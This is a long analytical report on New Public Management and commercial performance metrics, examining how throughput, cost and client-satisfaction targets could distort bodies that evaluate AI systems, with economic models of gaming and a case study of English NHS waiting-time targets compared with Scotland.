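# Business ontology in AI safety institutions: New Public Management and evaluators judged by throughput, cost and client satisfaction

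## New Public Management and the idea of business ontology

An evaluating body is an organisation or team whose product is a judgement on someone else's work. School inspectors, company auditors and crash-test laboratories are long-established examples, and the groups that test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous abilities are recent ones. They might state that a company's accounts are accurate, that a car protects its driver, or that a model will not help a novice build a weapon. The people who rely on such a statement can rarely tell how good it is, because they would have to repeat the examination, and they went to an examiner because they lacked the skill or access to do it themselves. A careless report can therefore look the same as a careful one for years.

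Other things about the report are much easier to see, and three of them serve as commercial metrics, which are measures of performance taken from business. Throughput is how many cases, tests or reports a body completes in a given time, or how quickly it completes each one. Cost is what the body spends, in total or per case. Client satisfaction is how content clients are with the service, and many evaluating bodies examine the work of their own clients.

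Four kinds of body produce such judgements in AI: government institutes that test models, independent evaluators that test them from outside the companies that build them, firms that sell audits, certificates and rankings to companies, and safety teams inside the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Most of these bodies are only a few years old, but the practice of judging public institutions by business measures is more than four decades old, and a large literature examines its results.

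### The reforms and their doctrines

New Public Management (NPM) refers to the reforms that brought business ideas such as targets, contracts, competition and customers into public bodies from the 1980s on. The political scientist Christopher Hood named it, and scholars still treat his article (Hood 1991) as the definitive statement of it. In their British Academy memoir *Christopher Hood*, Page and McLean (2025) counted some 20,000 citations of the article by the time of his death.

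Hood described NPM as a marriage of two streams of ideas. One was an economics of institutions that put its faith in incentives, open competition and the user's freedom to choose. The other was a business creed in which management is a portable skill that ranks above technical expertise, so that a good manager can run a hospital without being a doctor. He doubted that the couple were fully compatible, since "free to manage" and "free to choose" are different slogans. From the two together came seven doctrines:

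1. Hands-on professional management. A named person at the top controls the organisation and answers for it, as the chief executive of a government agency does.
2. Explicit standards and measures of performance. Managers state goals as numbers where they can: a passport office promises a passport within so many days.
3. Control by output. Money and rewards follow measured results, as when performance-related pay replaces a flat salary.
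4. Smaller, separate units. In the ten years from 1989 Britain moved more than three-quarters of its civil servants into semi-autonomous executive agencies, a change that Pemberton (2017), in *The New Public Management*, called extraordinary and that met remarkably little opposition.
5. Competition. Suppliers bid for fixed-term contracts, or users choose among providers. In Sweden the share of people in elderly care who live in privately owned homes went from 5 per cent in the 1990s to about 20 per cent, according to Lapuente and Van de Walle, in *The Effects of New Public Management on the Quality of Public Services*.
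6. Private-sector styles of management, including public relations. When Al Gore, then US vice-president, launched his plan for federal reform in 1993, a motivational consultant told the audience about Disney's customer strategies and then led them in a song from *Snow White*.
7. Discipline and parsimony. An office leaves vacant posts empty and expects the remaining staff to handle the same caseload.

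*A Government that Worked Better and Cost Less* (Hood and Dixon, 2015) is the source of the *Snow White* story and also traces the spread of the reforms. Britain was arguably first. In 1980 Michael Heseltine, a minister under Margaret Thatcher, declared that "the management ethos must run right through our national life". Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand enthusiastically adopted the same doctrines, which is why Hood did not attribute the movement to the political right alone. By the 1990s governments almost everywhere had a reform plan, some because voters liked governments that looked competent and others because international lenders asked for one.

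Governments applied NPM less evenly than its rhetoric suggested. Hood (2000), in *Paradoxes of public-sector managerialism, old public management and public service bargains*, pointed out that several of the earliest reformers (Britain, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the Scandinavian countries) already had a reputation for honest and effective administration, while Italy, whose citizens were petitioning to abolish whole ministries, reformed late and hesitantly. He also found that the freedom promised to managers often came with new process rules and new regulators to oversee them. NPM therefore created new evaluating bodies as well as changing existing ones, because somebody has to measure the outputs. The accounting scholar Michael Power, in *The Audit Society*, described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as medical, teaching and environmental audits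 joined financial ones.

### Lean, honest, robust

NPM's advocates presented it as a neutral instrument that governments with different priorities could use by changing the targets. Hood thought the usual academic complaint, that pursuing efficiency reduces equity, was too weak to refute this claim, because a minister who cares about equity can add it to the targets. A stronger objection would have to show that ordinary administrative values, which no official of any party would reject, require differently designed organisations. He sorted these values into three groups, labelled with Greek letters.

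| | Sigma | Theta | Lambda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Lean and purposeful | Honest and fair | Robust and resilient |
| What counts as failure | Waste | Bias, abuse of office | Breakdown, catastrophe |
| Currency | Money and time | Trust and entitlements | Security and survival |
| What managers control | Output | Process | Input and process |
| Spare capacity | Low | Medium | High |
| Goals | Fixed and single | In tension with one another | Several, and still emerging |

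A sigma organisation matches resources to a defined task and pays only for results. It needs checkable goals, and as few as possible, because each extra goal makes waste easier to hide. It divides the work among separate units, each of which guards its information as a commercial asset.

Theta values lead to a different design, in which how a job is done matters as well as how many jobs are done. The organisation therefore needs appeals, public reporting and independent investigators who can make trouble for the people in charge. Hood's example was the Fitzgerald Inquiry into corruption in Queensland, which effectively brought down the state government in 1989. An organisation based on lambda values needs back-up systems that duplicate normal capacity, separate teams that will not all make the same mistake, and staff who can admit errors without severe punishment. Hood added that an organisation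 built for resilience should avoid managing by measured output, because doing so increases the pressure to misinform.

Much of what protects honesty and resilience therefore looks like waste to anyone counting money and time. A second laboratory testing the same product looks like an unnecessary expense on a cost sheet, but on the lambda view the duplication is what provides resilience. The three families of values overlap in Hood's account, since dishonesty is frequently wasteful and sometimes ends in disaster. His hypothesis was that one design can often serve any two of them, that it will struggle to serve all three equally on any single feature of the organisation, and that it probably cannot do so on every feature. He read NPM as mainly an expression of sigma values. It depended on public servants being honest while removing some of the devices that had kept them honest, such as fixed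 salaries, permanent tenure and limits on the power of line managers. Countries like Britain and Australia could rely for a while on an inherited public service ethic, but an evaluating body founded a year ago has little of that inheritance.

Throughput and cost are plainly sigma measures in this scheme, since sigma values are measured in time and money. The value of an inspector or a test laboratory lies mostly in the other two columns, in giving honest verdicts and preventing disasters. Client satisfaction is harder to classify. It seems to belong under theta, because treating people decently is part of fairness. But theta also covers the prevention of "capture", in which a particular group bends a public body to its own purposes, and an examiner who sets out to please the people under examination is already partly captured.

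Hood acknowledged that this was an argument about design. In 1991 he had very little evidence on whether NPM saved money, let alone on whether any savings reduced honesty or safety.

### Fisher's business ontology

The British cultural theorist Mark Fisher wrote about the same reforms as someone who had worked under them. He taught at a further education college, part of a sector that the government had taken out of local authority control in the early 1990s and exposed to market pressure and central targets. In *Capitalist Realism*, Fisher (2009) used the name "business ontology" for the assumption that every institution, including hospitals and schools, should be run on business lines. He wrote that this assumption had taken hold over the previous thirty years and that it seems "simply obvious" to people who share it.

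Ontology is the branch of philosophy concerned with what exists, and the word is central to Fisher's argument. People can dispute a value but do not dispute what they take to be a fact about the world, and he held that an ideology succeeds fully only when its adherents stop seeing it as a value. A head teacher under a business ontology assumes that the school has customers and asks how satisfied they are, without first deciding whether it ought to have them. Four years later, in *Anti-Humanism and the Humanities in the Era of Capitalist Realism*, Fisher (2013) gave a second version, in which business metrics become the measure of all culture and the humanities therefore look like a luxury. This version is closer to the commercial metrics because it concerns how to measure an institution, whereas the earlier one concerns how to run it.

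Fisher also claimed that targets turn into ends in themselves "with iron predictability" wherever anyone introduces them, and that staff come to work on the audited picture of their performance instead of the performance itself. One of his examples was Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, which had begun to give colleges a "light" inspection if they could show that their internal assessment systems worked. In Fisher's view, this moved the surveillance from the inspectors to the college, and eventually to the lecturers, who had to monitor themselves all year round.

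The political criticism should be assessed separately from the factual claims. The criticism is that people have mistaken a choice for a necessity, and no performance statistic can settle that. A hospital may gain a good deal from a business method even if the belief that every institution should run as a business is false. That belief could also be a defensible political preference even if the reforms made in its name went badly. The factual claims can be tested, but Fisher supported them with only his own years in one college, some published accounts of university paperwork and an anthropological study of local government, which is thin evidence for a phrase as strong as "iron predictability". The later literature on gaming, where people meet a target in a way that defeats its purpose, offers much more evidence. Business language on its own doesn't prove that business methods are in use,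 since Hood found that governments often talked of freeing their managers while adding to the rules.

### What the reformers wanted, and what they got

The reformers were responding to real failings. In the older model, as Lapuente and Van de Walle describe it, the same public organisation usually paid for a service and supplied it, with no competitor to show whether it could be done better. Governments often rewarded poor work by sending extra money to the worst performers to help them catch up. Civil servants had flat salaries, secure posts and a duty to follow procedure, which gave them good reason to avoid risk and little reason to hurry. NPM offered someone to hold responsible, clear goals, and some choice of provider for users. Value for money matters to an evaluating body too. Money it spends on a needlessly slow inspection is unavailable for the next one, and a verdict that arrives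 after a decision has been made cannot inform it. Even Power, among the best-known critics of the spread of auditing, wrote in The Independent that without strict external oversight both government and business tend strongly towards fraud and waste. He objected that Britain had stretched one narrow form of audit too far.

The British reforms did poorly by their own standard of better government for less money. Hood and Dixon spent three years piecing together official figures for 1980 to 2010, and the Oxford Politics Blog's *What Do We Have to Show for Thirty Years of Makeovers* summarises what they found. The running costs of civil departments rose by about two-fifths after inflation, even as the civil service shrank by a third. The pay bill stayed roughly level, and the growth came from consultants, computer systems and other non-payroll items. Complaints to ombudsmen soared, above all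 in the 1990s, and legal challenges roughly doubled between the 1980s and the 1990s before levelling off outside immigration cases. The rise in legal challenges is much smaller if one counts only those that succeeded or got past the first stage. Pemberton adds that staff costs fell as a share of total government spending, which had itself grown, and that Hood and Dixon found no support for the common charge that the drafting of laws had deteriorated. Hood and Dixon concluded that government "cost a bit more and worked a bit worse". The figures are strong evidence that the reforms did not deliver the cheaper and better state they promised, but they cannot show that NPM caused the decline, because there is no unreformed Britain for comparison. Departments also kept redefining what counted as a running cost, which destroyed much of the evidence needed to judge their performance.

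Studies of single reforms are more favourable. Lapuente and Van de Walle, introducing a collection of them, concluded that NPM had been neither the catastrophe its critics described nor the cure its advocates promised, and that results depended heavily on context. One study in the collection covered France, Germany, Spain and Britain and found that moving work into agencies improved value for money in public contracting by 2.8 per cent, or €1.7 billion, over a decade. Another found that managers from the private sector were no less attached to impartiality than their colleagues. In Swedish elderly care, more competition had no significant effect on the quality of the service but improved residents' care plans. Better care plans are a real gain, but they are also the part of the work that an inspector can check on paper. Lapuente and Van de Walle caution that costs are easier to measure than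 quality, so a provider under pressure to save money has an incentive to reduce quality. Care home residents and their families will notice some of that reduction, but people reading a safety report will mostly be unable to tell if the quality of the work behind it has fallen.

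## What the research predicts for a body that evaluates

Economists and scholars of government have long studied how people behave when an employer manages them by the parts of their job that can be counted. Applied to an evaluating body, their results lead to five predictions. The body will do more evaluations, less carefully. Its work will bunch around deadlines and its results around pass marks. It will grow lenient towards whoever pays it or can complain about it, narrow its scope to cheap, standard tests, and vouch for procedures instead of what it evaluates. All five predictions depend on assumptions that hold only in some organisations.

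### Care against volume

An examiner has to produce reports and also look hard for flaws. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models work of this sort, with teachers as one of its main examples. A school can measure pupils' basic skills but has no good measure of their curiosity or creative thinking. Critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would neglect creative thinking to raise the scores.

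In the two-task version a worker divides effort between a measured task, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. The employer sees only a signal of the measured task,

x = t₁ + ε

where ε is random error with variance σ². The employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α₁ for each unit of x. The bonus that makes the two of them best off in total is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more of each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and r is the worker's dislike of risk. The result depends most on C₁₂, the rate at which one task gets harder as the worker does more of the other.

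Let t₁ be the volume of reports and t₂ the care taken over them. Suppose the count of reports is perfectly accurate, so that σ² is zero and the formula's denominator is 1. Suppose also that extra care is worth three times as much as extra volume (B₁ = 1, B₂ = 3), and that C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half because time spent on one is partly lost to the other. The best bonus is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. In practice the employer would pay no bonus, since a penalty on volume would lead staff to hold reports back. Counting the reports more accurately would not help, because the problem is that care is not measured. If the two tasks compete for exactly the same hours, any positive bonus draws all the effort away from care, and the best contract is a flat salary.

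This is output distortion, a gain on what the employer measures at the expense of what the employer does not. It depends on the sign of C₁₂. If doing one task makes the other easier, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is minus one half, the best bonus rises to 2.5. Software that runs routine tests could have that effect by letting an examiner finish more reports and spend more time following up odd results.

The case for flat pay also depends on staff who will do a fair amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume this, since people in their model enjoy working up to some limit. That seems plausible for a laboratory of committed specialists, but less so for the sluggish offices that the NPM reformers complained about. Holmstrom and Milgrom took their evidence from existing studies of business. American makers of electronic components tended to employ their own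 sales staff, rather than independent agents on commission, where they found individual sales hard to measure. So firms seem to avoid strong incentives when measurement is poor, but we can learn little from this about how much care an examiner would give up for a bonus.

### Deadlines, pass marks and gaming

According to *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a government that runs a service by targets has to believe that gaming will stay rare and that the measured part can stand for the whole. A few indicators work like dials that a manager can simply read, but more are "tin openers", which show where to start asking questions, and some of what matters leaves no usable data.

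Besides output distortion, Bevan and Hood draw two kinds of gaming from the history of the Soviet Union, which ran its factories on production targets for some sixty years. The ratchet effect arises when planners base next year's target on this year's performance. A test team that is allowed ten days and clears a model in six may be given only six next time, so it has a reason to use all ten. The threshold effect occurs when results bunch just inside a deadline or pass mark. Slow cases speed up, as the deadline intends, but quick ones can drift towards it because finishing early brings no reward. Tying targets to each unit's past results reduces the bunching but strengthens the ratchet effect, and a single target for everybody does the reverse.

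An evaluating body can produce threshold effects at its own deadlines and at the pass marks it sets for others. At a deadline, the worry is that an examiner with a hard question still open will give whichever answer is quickest to write. A cluster of decisions just before the deadline is weak evidence of this, since most people finish close to their deadlines. To detect it, someone has to compare how last-minute decisions and other decisions turn out later.

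How much gaming occurs depends on who works there. Bevan and Hood sorted providers into "saints", who report their own failures even when they don't share all the government's goals; "honest triers", who neither advertise their failures nor hide them; "reactive gamers", who share the goals but will game a target given reason and opportunity; and "rational maniacs", who don't share the goals and falsify data to hide what they do. One London hospital trust behaved like a saint in 2000 when it suspended its own heart and lung transplants after a run of bad results. When the government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, many practices acted as reactive gamers and stopped taking bookings further ahead than that. Even if most staff start out honest, they may not stay honest, because they see gamers being rewarded.

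A ministry that sees its test laboratory meeting every target cannot tell from outside whether the laboratory has done good work throughout, neglected whatever nobody measures, met the targets in a way that defeats their purpose, or made up the figures.

### Complaints and fees

*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) shows why client satisfaction is a poor check on officials when the client wants a particular answer, even though clients notice neglect. In its model, an official decides whether to grant a benefit, and the client knows whether the decision is right. Clients complain when they are wrongly refused but not when they are wrongly granted the benefit, so complaints never reveal undue leniency. An official who fears investigation can therefore avoid complaints by giving clients what they want.

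Let q be the chance that the official's own judgement is correct, c the chance that a superior investigates after a complaint, and n the chance that a superior checks a favourable decision that drew no complaint. An official who thinks the client should be refused will refuse only if

(1 − q) × c ≤ q × n

The left side is the risk of punishment for an honest refusal that turns out to be mistaken, and the right side is the risk of punishment for a dishonest approval. If the official is right 90 per cent of the time and superiors investigate every complaint, they must also check at least 11 per cent of the approvals nobody complained about. If the official is right only 70 per cent of the time, the minimum rises to 43 per cent.

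Few managers would choose to check satisfied clients' files for mistakes, because it is a poor use of an investigator's time. In one version of the model, where the cost of checking rises with the square of its probability, the policy that targets errors best always checks too few approvals to keep the official honest. The shortfall is small for an accurate official (10 per cent of approvals are checked, against the 11 needed) and larger for a poor one (30 against 43). Prendergast suggests three counterintuitive remedies: ignoring some valid complaints, checking more of the cases that seem fine, and giving officials more time, because an official who is surer of the answer has less to fear from refusing. A throughput target removes that extra time.

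In this model, the client is the organisation under examination and the benefit is a clean report. Prendergast's client pays no fee, but one is easy to add. Under an auditee-pays arrangement, the organisation chooses and pays its examiner, so an adverse report can lose the examiner a client whether the report is right or wrong. If that loss is half as large as the penalty for being caught in an error, keeping the accurate official of the earlier example honest requires checks on two-thirds of clean reports instead of 11 per cent. If it is more than four-fifths as large, even checking every clean report will not keep the examiner honest.

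Prendergast tested none of this directly. He pointed to press reports that American tax investigations fell sharply after Congress increased its oversight of the revenue service, and that auditors feared for their jobs. In a companion article, *Consumers and Agency Problems* (2002), he limited his argument, finding that clients' feedback improves decisions when they want the same outcome as the body's principal. Much therefore depends on whose satisfaction an evaluating body measures. An insurer who relies on a crash-test report wants it to be accurate, so the insurer's satisfaction is a much more useful signal than the carmaker's.

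Auditors do not always favour the companies that pay them. Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, cites a 1997 audit by Ernst & Young that found lethal dangers to Nike workers in Vietnam, even though companies commission and pay for audits of this kind. Concern for reputation counteracts the influence of the fee, because a clean report that nobody believes is worthless to the client who bought it.

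### Cheap tests and paper assurance

Holmstrom and Milgrom noticed that contracts for commercial buildings often reward the builder for finishing on time, while contracts for home improvements rarely do, although delay can be miserable for the homeowner. They argued that this is because commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can specify the quality and check it. Because strong incentives suit standardised work, a body whose funder wants to manage it by cost or output has a reason to make its own work more standardised.

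A body that distorts its output still runs all its tests but runs some of them carelessly, whereas a body that narrows its scope drops the expensive ones. An investigation into a danger nobody has tested for before may take months and find nothing, so it compares badly on a cost sheet with a standard test that a junior employee can repeat in an afternoon. However, standard tests let readers compare products, and a body that dropped an expensive test because the test had never found anything might be spending its money well.

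The cheapest way to evaluate an organisation is to examine its paperwork. In *The Audit Society*, and in a 1994 chapter with the same title, Power argued that auditors had moved from inspecting an organisation's work to inspecting its system for monitoring itself, as Fisher's college inspectors did. Organisations then rearranged their work to leave the right records. Power thought auditors and regulators could both benefit when the public expects more from an audit than it gets, because auditors charge fees that match the high expectations and regulators appear to be in control. The arrangement can survive a failed audit because outsiders can rarely tell whether an audit has succeeded.

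Maltby, who worked from the 1994 chapter, objected to this on several grounds. She argued that Power had declined to define an audit, which let him count a company's accounts, a hospital's records and an environmental survey as one phenomenon. He described the public as anxious people taking comfort in rituals, and left out the investors and employees who would gain from audits that worked and had campaigned for them. Some of what he treated as ritual also had practical uses, such as British electrical standards, which help to distinguish safe appliances from ones that can electrocute people. She suspected that the whole complaint came from professionals who disliked answering to anyone, "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable".

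Her strongest objection concerned evidence. Hood and colleagues had looked at public management in eight countries and found that the role of audit had declined. They suggested that Power's thesis was a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable, which means picking cases because they show the effect being studied. Power had already conceded in 2000 that many of his claims needed more empirical support, especially to show that the audit explosion was not only British. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) addressed the selection charge and added that the original book had no theory of how the effects persist. He now offers one that starts from the audit trail, the records an organisation keeps so that others can check it.

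These objections seriously weaken the claim that one kind of audit has spread through a whole society. They do not undermine the narrower prediction that an evaluating body under pressure to save money or time will put more of its effort into confirming that procedures exist and less into testing whether the thing works. That shift can be sensible. An inspector can't crash-test every car a factory builds, so he or she also has to examine how the factory controls its production.

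### Sixty days of testing

The cost of a hurried evaluation depends on what readers do with the result. Suppose an evaluator has 60 working days for testing AI models, and that t days of testing will find a flaw, if the model has one, with probability 1 − e^(−t/10). Every day has the same chance of exposing a flaw that is still hidden, so the later days add less. If every model has a flaw, the evaluator can expect these results:

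| Plan | Share of flawed models missed | Flaws found | Clean reports on flawed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 evaluations of 10 days | 37% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 12 evaluations of 5 days | 61% | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| 60 evaluations of 1 day | 90% | 5.7 | 54.3 |

If only half the models have a flaw, the last two columns halve and the comparison stays the same. Shorter evaluations find more flaws in total, so a developer who wants a list of things to fix should prefer them. This holds only when set-up is quick. If each evaluation takes two days to set up, six long ones find slightly more flaws than twelve short ones (3.3 against 3.1).

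The last column counts cases of false assurance, where a model with a serious flaw gets a clean report. The first two plans can be compared on the same twelve models, assuming that developers fix every flaw the evaluator finds. A flawed model with a clean report does one unit of harm, because its users take no precautions. The slower plan leaves six models untested, and each does h units of harm, where h is below 1 if users take precautions with untested models. Total harm is 2.2 + 6h for the slower plan and 7.3 for the quicker one. The quicker plan is therefore worse whenever h is below about 0.85, which means whenever precautions prevent more than about 15 per cent of the harm. If a clean report changes nobody's behaviour, h is 1 and the quicker plan does less harm, at 7.3 units against 8.2.

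Throughput therefore does harm mainly when people read a clean report as assurance. Publishing how many days each test took would limit the harm, because readers could allow for the difference. If half of all models have a flaw, a model with a clean report still has a 27 per cent chance of having one after ten days of testing and a 38 per cent chance after five.

### Where targets ought to work

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe their outputs and outcomes. Outputs are the work the staff do, and outcomes are what changes in the world as a result. In a production agency, such as an office that pays pensions, managers can observe both. In a procedural agency, they can observe outputs but not outcomes. The head of a workplace safety inspectorate, for example, knows how many factories the inspectors visited but has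 little idea how many injuries they prevented. In a craft agency, managers can observe outcomes but not outputs. Engineers may work far from headquarters, but anyone can see whether the dam they built holds. In a coping agency, such as a police patrol, managers can observe neither.

Targets should work best in production agencies, where managers can see whether the service has improved along with the numbers. In a procedural agency, targets reward staff for following the procedure, which leads to paper assurance. Managers in a coping agency mostly wait for alarms, and Prendergast borrowed Wilson's description of these managers to explain why officials become so afraid of complaints. The categories are rough, and a single agency usually contains several kinds of work. Carpenter (2020), in *On Categories and the Countability of Things Bureaucratic*, describes this kind of sorting as inductive,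 working from observed cases to groups.

New Zealand wrote a version of the distinction into law in its Public Finance Act of 1989, which separated outputs from outcomes. The reforms held department heads responsible for outputs and ministers for outcomes. *Getting better but feeling worse* (Gregory, 2000) called the separation "probably the purest statutory prescription for goal displacement" in any western democracy, because it drew effort towards whatever the department could count. Gregory doubted that a production model suited social work or probation, but he credited the reforms with huge improvements in financial management. *All the King's Horses and All the King's Men* (Gregory, 2003) records that by 2001 the head of the country's public service had come to think a strict split could be unhelpful or even destructive.

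An evaluating body's routine business, such as answering letters or publishing finished reports, is production work, and a target for it should do little harm. Its judgements are procedural work at best, because a test for a danger that has never materialised has no visible outcome, perhaps for years. If managers also cannot tell a deep examination from a shallow one, the work is closer to coping. The body can make part of the outcome visible through back-checks, in which someone independently re-measures a sample of cases to see whether the first examiner reported truthfully, or by planting a known flaw to see whether the examiner finds it. A volume target is safer in a body that regularly does either.

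### Signs, counter-evidence and the choice of cases

An outsider who wanted to test the predictions could look for the following.

| Prediction | Sign | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Output distortion | Reports per examiner rise, and back-checks turn up more missed flaws | Volume rises and back-checks find no more misses than before |
| Threshold effects | Decisions or scores crowd just inside a limit, and those cases turn out worse later | No crowding, or crowded cases that hold up as well as the rest |
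| Leniency | Examiners whom the client pays, or can complain about, pass cases that independent examiners fail | Both groups reach the same verdicts on the same cases |
| Scope narrowing | Costly or novel tests leave the programme while the dangers they covered remain | A body under cost pressure keeps or adds such tests |
| Procedure in place of the thing | Reports describe policies and records, and direct tests become rarer | Direct tests stay as common, or good paperwork reliably predicts good results in them |

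The older cases come from English hospitals, the US drug and patent offices, the US aviation regulator and Britain's Forensic Science Service. This report includes them because managers or ministers applied a commercial metric to each, and researchers or official inquiries left a record good enough to check. The AI cases cover the four kinds of body that now judge AI systems. Their records are shorter and often come from the bodies themselves.

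Hood and colleagues' criticism of Power also applies to cases picked in this way. Inquiries tend to follow failures, so a well-documented body is more likely to be one where something went wrong, and we can't use such cases to estimate how often commercial metrics do harm. They can show whether a mechanism operates in a real organisation and by what steps, and one clear exception is enough to refute Fisher's "iron predictability". The better cases include a comparison, as when England set hospital waiting-time targets with penalties that the rest of the United Kingdom did not copy, or when an experiment changes only how auditors are paid.

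The predictions apply to people who test AI models only by analogy, because the research behind them studied other kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about teachers, builders and sales staff, Bevan and Hood about the health service, and Prendergast about police and immigration officers. The analogy is weakest when it comes to what motivates staff. In the models, workers respond to pay and to the fear of investigation, but a small group that formed because its members were worried about AI may have an unusual number of what Bevan and Hood call saints, people who disclose their own shortcomings voluntarily.

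## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS) is tax-funded and free to patients, and it has long rationed planned surgery by making people wait. In the early 1990s some patients waited more than two years for an operation. In 2000 Tony Blair's government introduced targets and heavy penalties to shorten these waits. The policy covered only England because the government had handed health policy in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to new administrations the year before, and none of them copied the penalties. Hospitals treat patients rather than evaluate others' work, but the English targets offer a rare chance to compare organisations judged by throughput with similar ones nearby that did not face the same penalties. Several research teams have looked for the side effects that critics predicted.

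### Stars and penalties

Between 2001 and 2005 officials published annual ratings of zero to three stars for NHS trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other local services. Each rating was based on about 50 targets and indicators, but a few "key targets" counted most. From March 2001 no patient was supposed to wait more than 18 months for a planned operation, and ministers lowered the limit in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Emergency departments eventually had to deal with 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of "category A" calls, which might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. A service that reached fewer than 65 per cent in that time received six penalty points, enough on their own for a rating of zero stars.

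Managers had good reason to care about star ratings. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that the health secretary called the first 12 hospitals rated zero stars the "dirty dozen", and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. At one zero-rated hospital, nurses asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they were in uniform. Trusts with three stars got more freedom from central control.

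Bevan and Hamblin think the public shame mattered a great deal, although they concede that nobody has separated its effect from that of the threat to managers' jobs. They cite an experiment in Wisconsin in which researchers publicised a quality report on some hospitals, sent it privately to the managers of others, and gave a third group nothing. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve, even though poor scores lost them no patients. Bevan and Hamblin conclude from this that managers are unlikely to take a measurement system seriously if it gives them no reason to game it, so an effective system must include defences against gaming from the start.

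### Eight minutes for an ambulance

All four UK countries eventually adopted the eight-minute target, but only England attached star ratings to it. England met the target on average from 2003. Wales set the same deadline as England, missed it, and lowered its target to 65 per cent and then to 60. The Welsh service spent more per head than rural English services but performed worse. Scotland also stayed below 60 per cent, and Northern Ireland reached 51 per cent in 2005–06.

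Bevan and Hamblin's figures show that improvement within England closely followed each standard's weight in the ratings. Category B and C calls are the less urgent ones, and the longer time limit was 14 minutes in towns and 19 minutes in rural areas.

| Standard | Weight in the star rating | Services meeting it, 2000–01 (of 32) | Services meeting it, 2004–05 (of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 26 |
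| 95% of category A calls within the longer limit | Key target | 19 | 25 |
| 95% of category B and C calls within the longer limit | Minor, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of category B and C calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

This looks like output distortion, but it is fairly defensible, because a service with too few ambulances ought to send them to the most urgent calls first. Some services allegedly also moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls in time. That is harder to defend, and Bevan and Hamblin doubt that the people who wrote the policy would have accepted it.

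Staff also altered the records. When response times are recorded accurately, the number of calls tails off unevenly as the times lengthen, with no sudden change at eight minutes. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, plotted the times and found that around a third of English services had "corrected" late arrivals. The clearest cases had a spike at eight minutes and a shortage of calls just after it. The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections had raised a service's performance by at most 6 per cent, while performance had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999. Most of the recorded improvement therefore did not come from altered records.

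The definitions were a bigger weakness. Each service decided what counted as category A, and the share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms classified calls according to whether an ambulance could get there in time, although inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Auditors later found that the problem had continued in Wiltshire, where control-room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls in 2005 and 2006, up to three years after the inspectors had identified that service as one of the worst offenders.

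### What hospitals did to meet the limits

The hospital figures also improved. Bevan and Hood report that the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. By March 2003, according to the official count, almost nobody in England had waited over a year for a planned admission. In Scotland, 10 per cent of those on the waiting list had waited that long, as had 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

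Bevan and Hood then describe how some trusts had produced such figures. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. Some met a separate 12-hour limit on finding a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. For planned care, national auditors found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Spot checks at 41 trusts found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

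In the worst case, a large hospital's eye clinic met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, which Bevan and Hood think is probably an underestimate.

They concluded that nobody could tell how much of the improvement was real, because most of the data came from the trusts being assessed and nobody audited it systematically. The partial checks that existed were not reassuring. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96 per cent of emergency patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey reported this. People misjudge how long they have waited, but faulty memory seems unlikely to explain all of the 19-point gap.

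### England compared with Scotland

Inquiries and spot checks can reveal gaming, but they do not measure what patients gained or lost overall. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used Scotland as a comparison for what would have happened in England without the targets. They estimated that the target regime cut the share of people on the list who had waited over six months by around 20 per cent, and the share who had waited over a year by closer to 60 per cent. Their data could not show side effects, so they looked for them in a second paper.

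In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) used records of a tenth of England's planned admissions and half of Scotland's from April 1997 to March 2004, leaving out the year of transition. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in Scotland from the change in England over the same period. The result is the effect of the targets if waits in the two countries would otherwise have moved together. They roughly did before 2000, except that the longest English waits had already started to fall a little.

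Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days. The wait at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of patients exceeded, fell by 55 days, while the shortest waits rose by about a day. Planned admissions rose by 11 per cent and additions to the waiting list by 8 per cent, so hospitals had not shortened waits by turning people away. Emergency admissions and the length of hospital stays did not change significantly. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 1.7 per cent, and the death rate after heart attacks fell by 2.1 points, from an average of about 15.8 per cent.

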